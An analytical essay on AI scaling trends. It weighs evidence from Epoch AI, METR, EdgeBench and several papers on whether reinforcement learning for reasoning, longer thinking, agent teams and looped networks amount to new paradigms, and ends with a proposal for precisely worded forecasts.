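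Chess puzzles are a narrow test, and even the extrapolation stops at 10²¹ operations, about a ten-thousandth of what Ord assumes a leading model's pretraining uses. Shen and colleagues found the same general pattern when they trained a billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and compared 14 stages of its pretraining. Their law is also a straight line, which they chose because most of their runs were too short to show a ceiling. It fails on easy puzzles, nearly all of which strong models have solved.

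The same reasoning applies to Ord's figures. Suppose a model's score is a × log P + b × log Q, where P is pretraining compute and Q is reinforcement learning compute. For a fixed total, the best split has P and Q in the ratio a to b. Ord combined his exchange rate with older estimates for inference to conclude that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining. A millionfold increase is six tenfold steps and a hundredfold increase is two, so b is a third of a, and reinforcement learning should get a quarter of the compute budget. That is close to the share Shen and colleagues found in chess, but the agreement is probably a coincidence, since both numbers are rough and the formula ignores the interaction they measured. The calculation still changes the meaning of Ord's result, because a developer who keeps this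 split and multiplies the whole budget by ten gains a + b, a third more than from scaling pretraining alone. Reinforcement learning with such a low slope could not replace pretraining, but it would still be worth scaling alongside it.

### How far the two stages scale alike

Amodei said that reinforcement learning scales just as pretraining does, and he is right about the shape of the curves. In both, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute. Ord accepts this too, writing in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026) that all kinds of compute scaling are quite inefficient and cannot continue forever.

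The claim is much less certain for the rate of return. Ord's slopes suggest that reinforcement learning improves performance less for each tenfold increase in compute, but they come from one company's early recipes, and better recipes have steeper curves. No developer has published a fair comparison, which would need curves over several orders of magnitude, with the length of answers held fixed and with model size and training problems growing as they do in pretraining.

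The progress of 2026 does not settle the matter either. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning from reinforcement learning that used little compute, and the models that later proved open problems in mathematics were far ahead of GPT-5. The curve may have continued further than he expected, developers may have spent more compute on reinforcement learning, or they may have found better recipes and used more inference. The published results do not include the compute figures needed to distinguish these explanations.

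## How large the 2024 shift was

AI companies rarely publish how much compute went into each model, but outsiders can estimate the size of the shift from test scores. They can estimate how much more pretraining a conventional model would have needed to match o1, or check whether AI progress sped up after reasoning models appeared.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to bring the same benefit. To estimate it for a reasoning model, researchers fit a curve relating pretraining compute to scores on a test for conventional models from one family. They use the curve to find how much compute a conventional model would need to match the reasoning model's score, then divide that by the pretraining compute of the reasoning model's conventional counterpart.

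Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fitted curve is

score = 1 / (1 + √(C₀ / C))

where C is a model's pretraining compute and C₀ is the amount that the conventional counterpart used. The counterpart scores 50%, because for that model C equals C₀. If the reasoning model scores 75%, √(C₀ / C) has to be 1/3, so C is nine times C₀ and the compute-equivalent gain is 9.

Small differences in score change the gain a great deal. A reasoning model that scored 70% would have a gain of 5.4, compared with 16 at 80% and 361 at 95%. The curve is almost flat at 95%, so each further point takes an enormous amount of compute.

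Epoch AI applied the method in 2025. On the GPQA science questions, it estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pretraining compute to match o1 at its high setting. It repeated the exercise on two mathematics tests and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. OpenAI probably got this gain with less than 20% more training compute. Epoch AI thought the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests.

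Epoch AI estimated that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to Claude's gain. Ord revised that estimate to attribute more of the gain to longer answers. Because the two contributions multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means about 3.2 times from each, not 5.

The benefit was also uneven. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models. There was little or no visible benefit on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph, or on a test of fiction writing. Neither has been as easy to train for as mathematics. But reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers, so how easily answers can be checked does not fully predict where reasoning helps. The share of ordinary work that gained nothing could well be higher than 10%, because benchmarks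 tend to have clear answers, which makes them unusually suited to reasoning models.

### How far to trust the estimate

Epoch AI described several aspects of its own method as "quite suspicious". A reasoning model has no single compute-equivalent gain, because the gain depends on how long the model thinks. Epoch AI also had few models to fit, and some may have been trained on the test questions.

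Another problem probably makes the estimate too low. Newer models in a family tend to have better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve is fitted as if compute caused the whole improvement. This makes extra compute look more effective than it is, so the curve understates how much more compute a conventional model would need to catch up.

Epoch AI also had to guess which conventional model each reasoning model came from. It considered pairing GPT-4o with o3 the most speculative match, because OpenAI might have built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1. OpenAI has since published the pretraining loss of its models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss leaves out the reinforcement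 learning that follows pretraining. So whichever base model o3 had, it predicted text about as well as GPT-4o's did, and better pretraining can explain little of the difference in their capability scores.

### Whether a tenfold gain is exceptional

Amodei counted occasional tenfold gains in efficiency as shifts of an existing curve. The gain from o1 was also about tenfold, so by size alone it would count as a very good improvement to the existing paradigm rather than a new one.

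The natural reply is that a tenfold gain in efficiency is normally fixed. It makes every training budget worth ten times as much, and another tenfold gain requires another invention. But with reasoning models, developers and users can increase the gain by using more compute. Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to gain more when it was allowed more thinking tokens.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, allows a rough check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores below are from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

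| Model | Index score | Lead over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 8.3 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 13.3 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 17.7 |

GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pretraining of its predecessors. If that increase added 8.3 points to its score, and each further tenfold increase would add the same, o1's lead corresponds to about 40 times the pretraining and o3's to about 140 times. These figures are very uncertain because they depend on a single model. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4.5's score runs from 135 to 139, and across that interval the figure for o1 ranges from about 20 times to about 250 times.

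The growth in the gain from o1 to o3 is more informative than either number because pretraining stayed roughly the same. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and its pretraining loss was still about the same as GPT-4o's.

That last condition matters because some ordinary improvements also become more valuable with scale. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on methods that only help in larger training runs. A gain that grows as developers scale pretraining would still belong to the old paradigm. For o1 to count as more than a large efficiency gain, the gain has to grow with spending on something other than pretraining, and it did. The size of the gain in 2024 has little bearing on this, since it mostly reflects how much OpenAI had spent by then.

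### Exchanging inference for pretraining

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured how well thinking longer can substitute for a larger model in the board game Hex. Andy Jones trained programs in the style of AlphaZero and found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search during play. The two kinds of compute were almost equally effective, but Hex is a small game with perfectly clear rules.

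Charlie Snell and his colleagues made a similar comparison for language models in 2024, shortly before o1, in experiments included in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026). They had a version of Google's PaLM 2 use extra computation either to revise its answer several times in a row or to search among possible solution steps with a verifier that scored each step. Easy questions benefited most from revision, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. By choosing the method to suit the question's difficulty, the researchers could match or beat the usual approach of sampling many answers and keeping the best, with as little as a quarter of the computation.

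They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered immediately. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the same total compute for pretraining and use. Suppose that both models train on P tokens and the large one generates T tokens over its lifetime. At 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each generated one, the totals are equal when the small model generates k times as many tokens, where

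k = 14 + 39 × P / T

If users need only a tenth as many tokens as the model saw in pretraining, the compute saved in training lets the small model use about 400 times as many tokens per question as the larger one. If they need ten times as many as in pretraining, the small model can use only about 18 times as many per question, because the same saving is spread over a hundred times as many questions.

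The small model generally did better on easy questions or when expected use was light, but the larger model did better on hard questions with heavy use. The popular claim that a small model can match one 14 times larger is therefore true only under certain conditions. The result also comes from a model without o1's kind of training.

Epoch AI's figures for Claude allow a later but rougher estimate of the rate at which inference compute substitutes for training compute. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by 10 to 20 and contributed about half, on a log scale, of a roughly tenfold gain, so it had about the same effect as tripling the pretraining. Jones found a better rate in Hex, where 15 times the search had the same effect as 10 times the training. One pair of models can't establish a general rate, and the comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning that made the extra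 tokens useful.

Snell concludes that training and inference-time compute are not quite interchangeable, because inference-time compute causes delay and repeats much of the same work for related questions. One of his remedies, "sleep-time compute", lets a model process a document before anyone asks about it. This compute is then spread across all the later questions, as training compute is. The method helps most when there are many questions about the same document and the model can predict them.

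### A break in Epoch AI's index

The second way to measure the shift is by the pace of progress. Epoch AI first reported a speed-up using data up to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the best index score at each date. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before the point where the lines met and by about 15 a year after it.

Epoch AI's best estimate for the date of the change was April 8, 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. Its 90% interval, March 2023 to August 2024, also ended before the release. Taken literally, these dates would mean that reasoning models did not start the acceleration.

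A simpler explanation is that Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet, which cannot represent a sudden jump. In September 2026 it fitted separate lines to the record-setting models of each kind, and found gains of 6 points a year for conventional models and 14 for reasoning models. At o1's release, the reasoning line was already nearly 5 points above the conventional one, about nine months of progress at the old rate. The two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards, so a jump in September 2024 could look like a gradual acceleration that began in the spring.

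Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea of a jump more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each data set and comparing how well they predicted the following six months. Separate lines for conventional and reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures: the capabilities index, the length of software tasks that models can do, and a combined mathematics score. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of conventional models.

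However, some smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on each of these measures. The data are strong evidence that progress sped up, but it is less clear whether it did so at one moment. The fourth measure, from the machine learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that developers had been training for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

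The slopes also depend on the scale. Nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 on the index is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160. If points at the top are easier to gain, some of the acceleration comes from the scale. A more basic limitation is that Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the line of 14 points a year reflects everything developers improved in 2025 and 2026, including pretraining.

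### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. It times people on software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

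*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the longer trend, so there was no clear break six months after o1. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledged that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used METR's tasks and put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported a doubling time of four months on METR's original plot and said some capabilities were still improving exponentially on the updated one.

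| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's original plot, as reported in November 2026 | 4 months | 8 times |

The last row is less certain than the others because METR's older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The 2026 update added much longer tasks. Even so, an increase in growth from about threefold to eightfold a year is substantial.

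The break is smaller in the results for individual models than in the index. According to the METR results that Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9 minutes, o1-preview 22, the full o1 39 and o3 91. But the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model, reached 30 minutes. The intervals around these numbers overlap widely, so Claude may not have been ahead of o1-preview, but o1-preview was clearly not far ahead of conventional models. It also scored only slightly better than Claude on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

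Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning would lead to a time horizon of about eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but that scaling up reinforcement learning had not produced a very large jump.

There is some reason to connect the growth with reasoning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of METR's paper, attributes longer time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought should improve both. As the ten-step example showed, a moderate gain in reliability on each step can greatly increase the chance of completing a long task.

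It is doubtful how far any of this applies to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from index scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The speed-up was measured mainly on programming and mathematics, the subjects that suit RLVR best, so part of it may be specific to those subjects.

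### What else changed

Besides building reasoning models, developers after 2024 spent more money, collected different data and began to use AI for their own research. Any of these changes could make a trend steeper.

Better pretraining is the easiest explanation to rule out for the first speed-up, at least at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell slowly, by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and a single straight line fits the whole period, both before and after o1. OpenAI's models became much more capable in those years without a matching improvement in how well they predicted text.

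Total training compute does not explain the difference well either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less than twice as much compute as GPT-4o, and that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much as GPT-5, but GPT-5 scored 150 on the index, three points more than Grok 4. These rough estimates leave out the resources spent on experiments and on building training tasks, which may have grown considerably. The effect of new data is harder to separate from the shift itself, since RLVR needs large collections of checkable problems that pretraining did not.

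AI-written code is a poor explanation for faster AI progress in 2024, when models could do little research on their own, but a serious one for 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI doing AI research probably caused most of this acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

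In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the first speed-up was limited to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, but only in late 2025. The writer asked whether the second speed-up might simply have come from Anthropic starting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

Epoch AI's scores broadly fit this description. OpenAI's best score rose less than 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It then rose about 16 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and then about 22 a year until June 2026. Anthropic was also improving quickly before it had a reasoning model, gaining nearly 8 points in the eight months from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024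 to the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October.

The conventional trend of 6 points a year seems less likely to be a fixed rate for pretraining, because Anthropic's conventional models were improving quickly while OpenAI's were improving slowly. If OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining, part of its later acceleration would be a recovery from an unusually slow period.

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the break, which weakens this explanation. nostalgebraist can answer that Anthropic started with little reinforcement learning and scaled it up later, but outsiders can't check the amounts. The two explanations can both be partly right. Davidson accepts that AI has made researchers more productive, but attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for the same amount of research. If reinforcement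 learning is the main cause, other companies should speed up once when they scale it, then continue at a steady rate. If AI research labour is the main cause, the rate should keep rising as models improve.

### Pace and paradigms

A change of pace is weak evidence of a new paradigm, as events in 2026 show. Cotra and Denain found that from February 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast as before. This break was sharper than any that followed o1, but it occurred in pretraining, the oldest kind of scaling. gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This explanation is informed guesswork, but if it is right, the speedup required no new method of the kind that o1 introduced.

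The faster fall in loss also did not produce a matching break in Epoch AI's index. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a better base model will not necessarily make better use of a long chain of thought. In 2024 and 2025 the index had sped up while the loss kept to its old trend, so each measure has now sped up without the other.

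A new paradigm could also arrive without speeding up progress. If gains from pretraining had been running out in 2024, reinforcement learning might only have kept progress at its old rate. Graphs of progress would then show no change in slope, even though developers had changed what they scaled, what data they needed and what each answer cost. Forecasters would care a great deal whether the slope had doubled, but they would still have to look at how developers used their compute to know whether the paradigm had changed.

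## Later scaling axes and the problem of counting paradigms

Since o1, researchers have found several more quantities to scale, including the hours an agent spends on one task, the number of agents working together, and the number of times each token passes through the same layers of a network. If o1 began a new paradigm by opening a scaling axis, each of these might count as another paradigm. Longer thinking, the axis that o1 made famous, has also changed since 2024.

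### Thinking past the training limit

Suppose a developer trains a model with chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens. Its performance may stop improving beyond that length, or it may keep improving at a million tokens, although the model never worked that long in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), published by Forethought in November, calls this continued improvement "compute extrapolation". The term covers only methods that a model learns in training, such as long chains of thought, and not methods that people apply from outside, such as majority voting.

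Tillman did not want one enormous training task to change the result, since a model learns little from a single task. He therefore starts counting at N, the compute per task at which 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that use N or less. If a model writes a million answers of 10,000 tokens and 100 answers of a million tokens in training, the long answers make up just under 1% of all the tokens, so N is 10,000 tokens. If it wrote 1,000 long answers instead, they would make up 9% of the tokens and N would be a million tokens, even though 99.9% of the answers would be short.

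Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares progress beyond N with the earlier trend. If f(C) is the score that the trend below N predicts for compute C, the slope is the number p for which

actual score = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

In this invented example, N is 100,000 tokens and the earlier trend was 10 points for each tenfold increase.

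| Tokens per task | Earlier trend | No extrapolation | Some extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 million | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| 10 million | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 100 million | 90% | 60% | 70% |

The model in the last column has a slope of 0.5 up to 10 million tokens and then stops improving, so its ceiling is 100 times N. Tillman suspects that many real ceilings are a thousand to a million times N, or that there are none.

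He believes that o1 and R1 could not extrapolate and that laboratories began to master extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. OpenAI has not said how long o1's chains of thought were in training, so the direct evidence comes from open models. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave several of them up to 32,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, about one and a half to two times their training limits. Raising the allowance from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought virtually no gain. Ordinary reinforcement learning would be expected to produce this result, because it rewards a model only for answers it finishes within the training limit.

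Setlur and colleagues also found that a model extrapolates only if it is better at checking answers than at producing them. They trained a small Llama model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, in which a wrong equation is easy to spot. With a training limit of about 1,000 tokens or less, the model kept improving at 8 to 16 times that limit. On long multiplication, which the model was bad at checking, 16 times the compute raised accuracy by 2% at most. When they first fine-tuned the model on examples that verified each step, it extrapolated on multiplication too.

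*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) got much further with a simple change. Its model reasons for a while, summarises its progress in a paragraph or two, discards the reasoning and continues from the summary. It can do this for many rounds, none longer than those it practised in training. A model with 4 billion parameters and a training limit of 16,000 tokens scored 40% on a 2025 mathematics contest at that limit and nearly 70% with 512,000 tokens, 32 times as many. Earlier methods had stopped improving at three or four times the training limit. Training sometimes started from stored summaries of earlier attempts, so the model had practised parts of longer chains. This makes its exact N debatable, but a factor of 32 is large enough to allow for that.

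Outsiders don't know N for the leading commercial models, so the evidence about them is indirect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such models with different token limits, and its *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. On short cybersecurity exercises, the leading models' time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

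Companies may have started training on tasks of that length, in which case these models are not extrapolating. Longer tasks also take more tokens just to carry out, as Greenblatt pointed out for Redwood Research, so part of the improvement comes from no longer stopping a model halfway. The gains are also uneven. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise found much smaller gains there than in difficult mathematics and cybersecurity. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, which agrees with the multiplication experiment.

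The most extreme case came in September 2026, when 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, lists 88 hours of work, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost at "millions of dollars". If R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers averaged 10,000 tokens, its whole reinforcement learning run produced 53 billion tokens, less than half the Navier–Stokes total.

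OpenAI is unlikely to have trained the model on many tasks of this size, because reinforcement learning compares several attempts at each problem and every attempt would have cost millions. So the agents were probably extrapolating beyond their training, at least as a group. But this is only one result, and without knowing how far 100 or 1,000 agents would have got, nobody can calculate how performance changes with the number of agents.

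### Time spent on a task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, measured how AI agents improve over hours of work. It has 134 tasks in areas such as software, science, formal mathematics and office work, and human experts had spent an average of 57 hours on each. An agent can run its own tests any number of times and submit its work to a separate judge, which scores it on hidden cases and returns feedback. Five models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task.

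On individual tasks, scores stayed flat for hours and then jumped. The best score so far, averaged over all 134 tasks, followed the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, with hours of work in place of compute and a starting score of zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the five models, averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after 2 hours, 45.7 after 4 and 51.3 after 12.

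The curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average scores, but a close fit is easier to get when a best score so far can never fall, averaging removes most of the noise, and the formula has three adjustable numbers. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39. A straight line against the logarithm of time had a typical error of 0.72, so the flattening is real even if the exact formula is uncertain. The researchers also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest to within a point, but the full period was less than twice as long. Hours are also an awkward unit because they depend on how fast a company's servers run. An unreliable service may partly explain why GPT-5.4 strayed from its forecast.

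A more useful experiment tested whether the agents learn during a run or just make more attempts. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 hours straight or made six fresh 2-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the fresh attempts 36.1. The agent therefore made some use of its experience, which it kept in its context and files.

*EdgeBench* also compares successive models. On 18 tasks where all the models started at about the same level, GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved about eight times as much within two hours as GPT-5-Codex, from seven months earlier. The researchers estimate that this "learning speed" doubles about every three months. Chen (2026), in *China’s ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom*, wrote that agents "can double their learning speed every three months" by interacting with their environments over long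 periods. But the doubling comes from replacing the model with a newer one, and progress slows down within a run.

### Teams of agents and looped networks

Added agents may just repeat each other's work. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams to avoid this. Each team is four copies of a small language model that work in parallel and can message each other, with no set roles. The training resembles GRPO but compares whole teams. If a team does better than other teams on the same problem, the training makes every token its members wrote more likely.

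In one task, each agent knows one number and the team has to list all the numbers in order. Teams of four succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent earned a reward only for its own answer. With individual rewards, many agents learned to wait for the others' numbers and never send their own. The task is harder for larger teams because each agent needs a message from every other agent. If each message has a 95% chance of being sent, read and recorded correctly, an agent that needs three has an 86% chance of a complete list, and one that needs fifteen has a 46% chance. The trained teams kept their advantage over the alternatives up to twelve agents, but at sixteen every method struggled.

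In the other task, the agents search a maze for an exit. One agent can find it alone, so the fair comparison is with an equal number of agents that trained and searched separately. Six communicating agents succeeded about seven percentage points more often than six separate ones. The advantage disappeared in the largest groups, where separate agents almost always found the exit. Jha and colleagues used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and trained each version once, so these results are preliminary.

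Looped networks, so far the weakest of the new axes, add computation without adding text. An ordinary network passes each token through a stack of layers once, while a looped network passes it through the same layers several times. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that scores rose with the number of loops, but that looped models fell further behind ordinary networks with the same number of separate layers as that number grew. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls looping part of "a newer paradigm", but tries to fix the "unreliable scaling behavior" of such models.

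### A rule for counting

If every quantity that improves results is a paradigm, there are now at least eight: model size, training data, reinforcement learning, the length of the chain of thought, the number of samples, hours of work, agents, and loops. Context length could be a ninth, since increasing it from 200,000 to a million tokens raised Opus 4.8's score on *EdgeBench* after 12 hours by 4.4 points. A word that covers all of these is not very informative. But if a paradigm requires a fundamentally new idea about intelligence, as Christiano's criterion would suggest, no new paradigm appeared between GPT-3 and the Navier–Stokes proof, and the word is useless for describing what developers did in those years.

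A rule between these extremes could require two things of a new axis:

- **Range:** performance keeps rising as the quantity grows by several orders of magnitude, with the others fixed.
- **No substitute:** nobody could feasibly have bought the same gain on the older axes.

"Several" could mean at least three, and "feasibly" could mean within the largest developer's budget at the time. Pretraining compute meets this standard only if model size and data grow together, because the gains flatten when either is fixed. The rule therefore has to count quantities that must grow together as one axis, which causes problems later.

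Majority voting has too little range, because its gains flatten before 100 samples. Repeated sampling does much better when a program can recognise a correct answer, as in the graph-colouring task that ProRL's starting model mastered within 2,048 attempts. Whether a procedure has enough range can therefore depend on the task.

Reinforcement learning seems to scale over a wide enough range. Ord's second curve rises over four tenfold increases, but the answers probably grew longer too, so the other axes were not held fixed.

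Whether more pretraining could have replaced reinforcement learning depends on the date and the test. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a central estimate that o1's gain was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining, roughly the increase GPT-4.5 received. Pretraining could therefore feasibly have replaced o1's reinforcement learning on science questions. It probably could not have done so in contest mathematics, where GPT-4.5 scored far below even the small reasoning model o3-mini. For o3, Epoch AI's index implies an equivalent of about 140 times the pretraining, which no developer could have afforded soon. By this rule, reinforcement learning was a borderline case when o1 came out and a fairly clear new paradigm by o3.

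Long chains of thought pass the test only with compute extrapolation. The open models that Setlur and colleagues tested stopped improving at around 16,000 tokens. If a short answer takes 1,000 tokens, that is little more than one order of magnitude longer. AISI found newer models still improving at more than 100 million tokens, about five orders of magnitude longer than a short answer. Compute extrapolation is therefore better described as extending an existing axis than as a new one, even though Tillman thinks it could matter more than the original discovery.

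Inference compute can substitute for training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times (10^1.4) the inference compute to perform as well. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about 140 times the training compute (10^(3/1.4)), more than a developer could quickly buy. The rate can't hold indefinitely, because MIRI also found that performance levelled off at some number of tokens in every period it examined.

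Under the rule, reinforcement learning and long chains of thought could count as one paradigm or two. A developer can vary them separately, which suggests two. But a base model makes poor use of a long chain, and much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. If model size and data count as one axis because they only work together, it is hard to explain why reinforcement learning and long chains should not.

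The results are least clear for multi-agent work. Jha and colleagues increased the number of agents only from four to sixteen, which is far too small a range. OpenAI used 10,000 agents but published no comparison with fewer. In the maze, eight separate agents did about as well as six that communicated, so using a third more agents helped about as much as communication. In the number task, separate agents could not succeed, but only because the researchers had divided the numbers among them. A single agent with the whole list could have sorted it. A better test would use a problem too large for any one agent's context and give a team the same total number of tokens as a single agent that keeps notes.

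Hours of work may not be a separate axis. An agent that works longer also writes more tokens, so *EdgeBench* could be measuring the same thing as AISI in different units. *EdgeBench* differs in giving agents feedback from the judge. To find out whether the feedback matters, researchers would have to give agents the same number of tokens with and without it.

### Predictions about "the current paradigm"

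People can use the rule to identify a paradigm only after developers have scaled it, but they make predictions before then, often about a category instead of a method. Chollet's 2024 prediction was about language models, and the AAAI survey question was about "current AI approaches". In both cases, people could argue afterwards about what those terms covered.

Suppose a critic said in early 2025 that reasoning models would never solve a Millennium Prize Problem. After the Navier–Stokes proof, the critic could say that the prediction was about single models and that 10,000 agents exchanging messages are a different kind of system. An opponent could answer that these were just reasoning models working in parallel. If the attempt had failed, the critic could have counted it as a failure of reasoning models, and the opponent could have objected that teams of agents were still a new and immature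 technique. Both definitions of a reasoning model are reasonable, so the result can't show who was right.

The two could have avoided this by listing the permitted methods in advance, together with a task, a budget and a date. For example:

> By December 31, 2028, no AI system will average 90 points or more on the 83 EdgeBench tasks that ByteDance has kept private, using at most 72 hours and one billion output tokens per task, if its developers used only the following methods:
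>
> - pretraining a transformer without loops to predict the next token
> - fine-tuning it on example answers
> - policy-gradient reinforcement learning, with rewards from programs, people or other models
> - during the task, chains of thought, repeated sampling, voting, ordinary software tools, written notes and any number of copies that exchange text, with all parameters fixed

This prediction avoids the terms "paradigm", "language model" and "reasoning model", so whether it is true doesn't depend on what anyone calls the system. If a system reaches 90 points with these methods, the prediction is false. If the only system to reach 90 points changes its parameters while it works, the prediction is true, and Sutton's case for learning after release becomes stronger. If no system reaches 90 points, the prediction is also true, but this would be weak evidence that an idea is missing, because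 the token limit might have been too low.

The list has to cover borderline methods. Looped networks are easy to overlook because they are still transformers, so the example excludes them by name. A forecaster can also make a prediction safer by permitting very few methods. For instance, few agents would do well on a 72-hour task without written notes, and their failure would not be evidence about the methods people actually use. Someone who expects the opposite result should therefore agree to the list first.

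Secrecy is harder to deal with, because companies rarely describe their training in enough detail for outsiders to check it against such a list. The forecasters could have an independent auditor inspect the methods in confidence, and agree in advance that an unaudited score counts for neither side.
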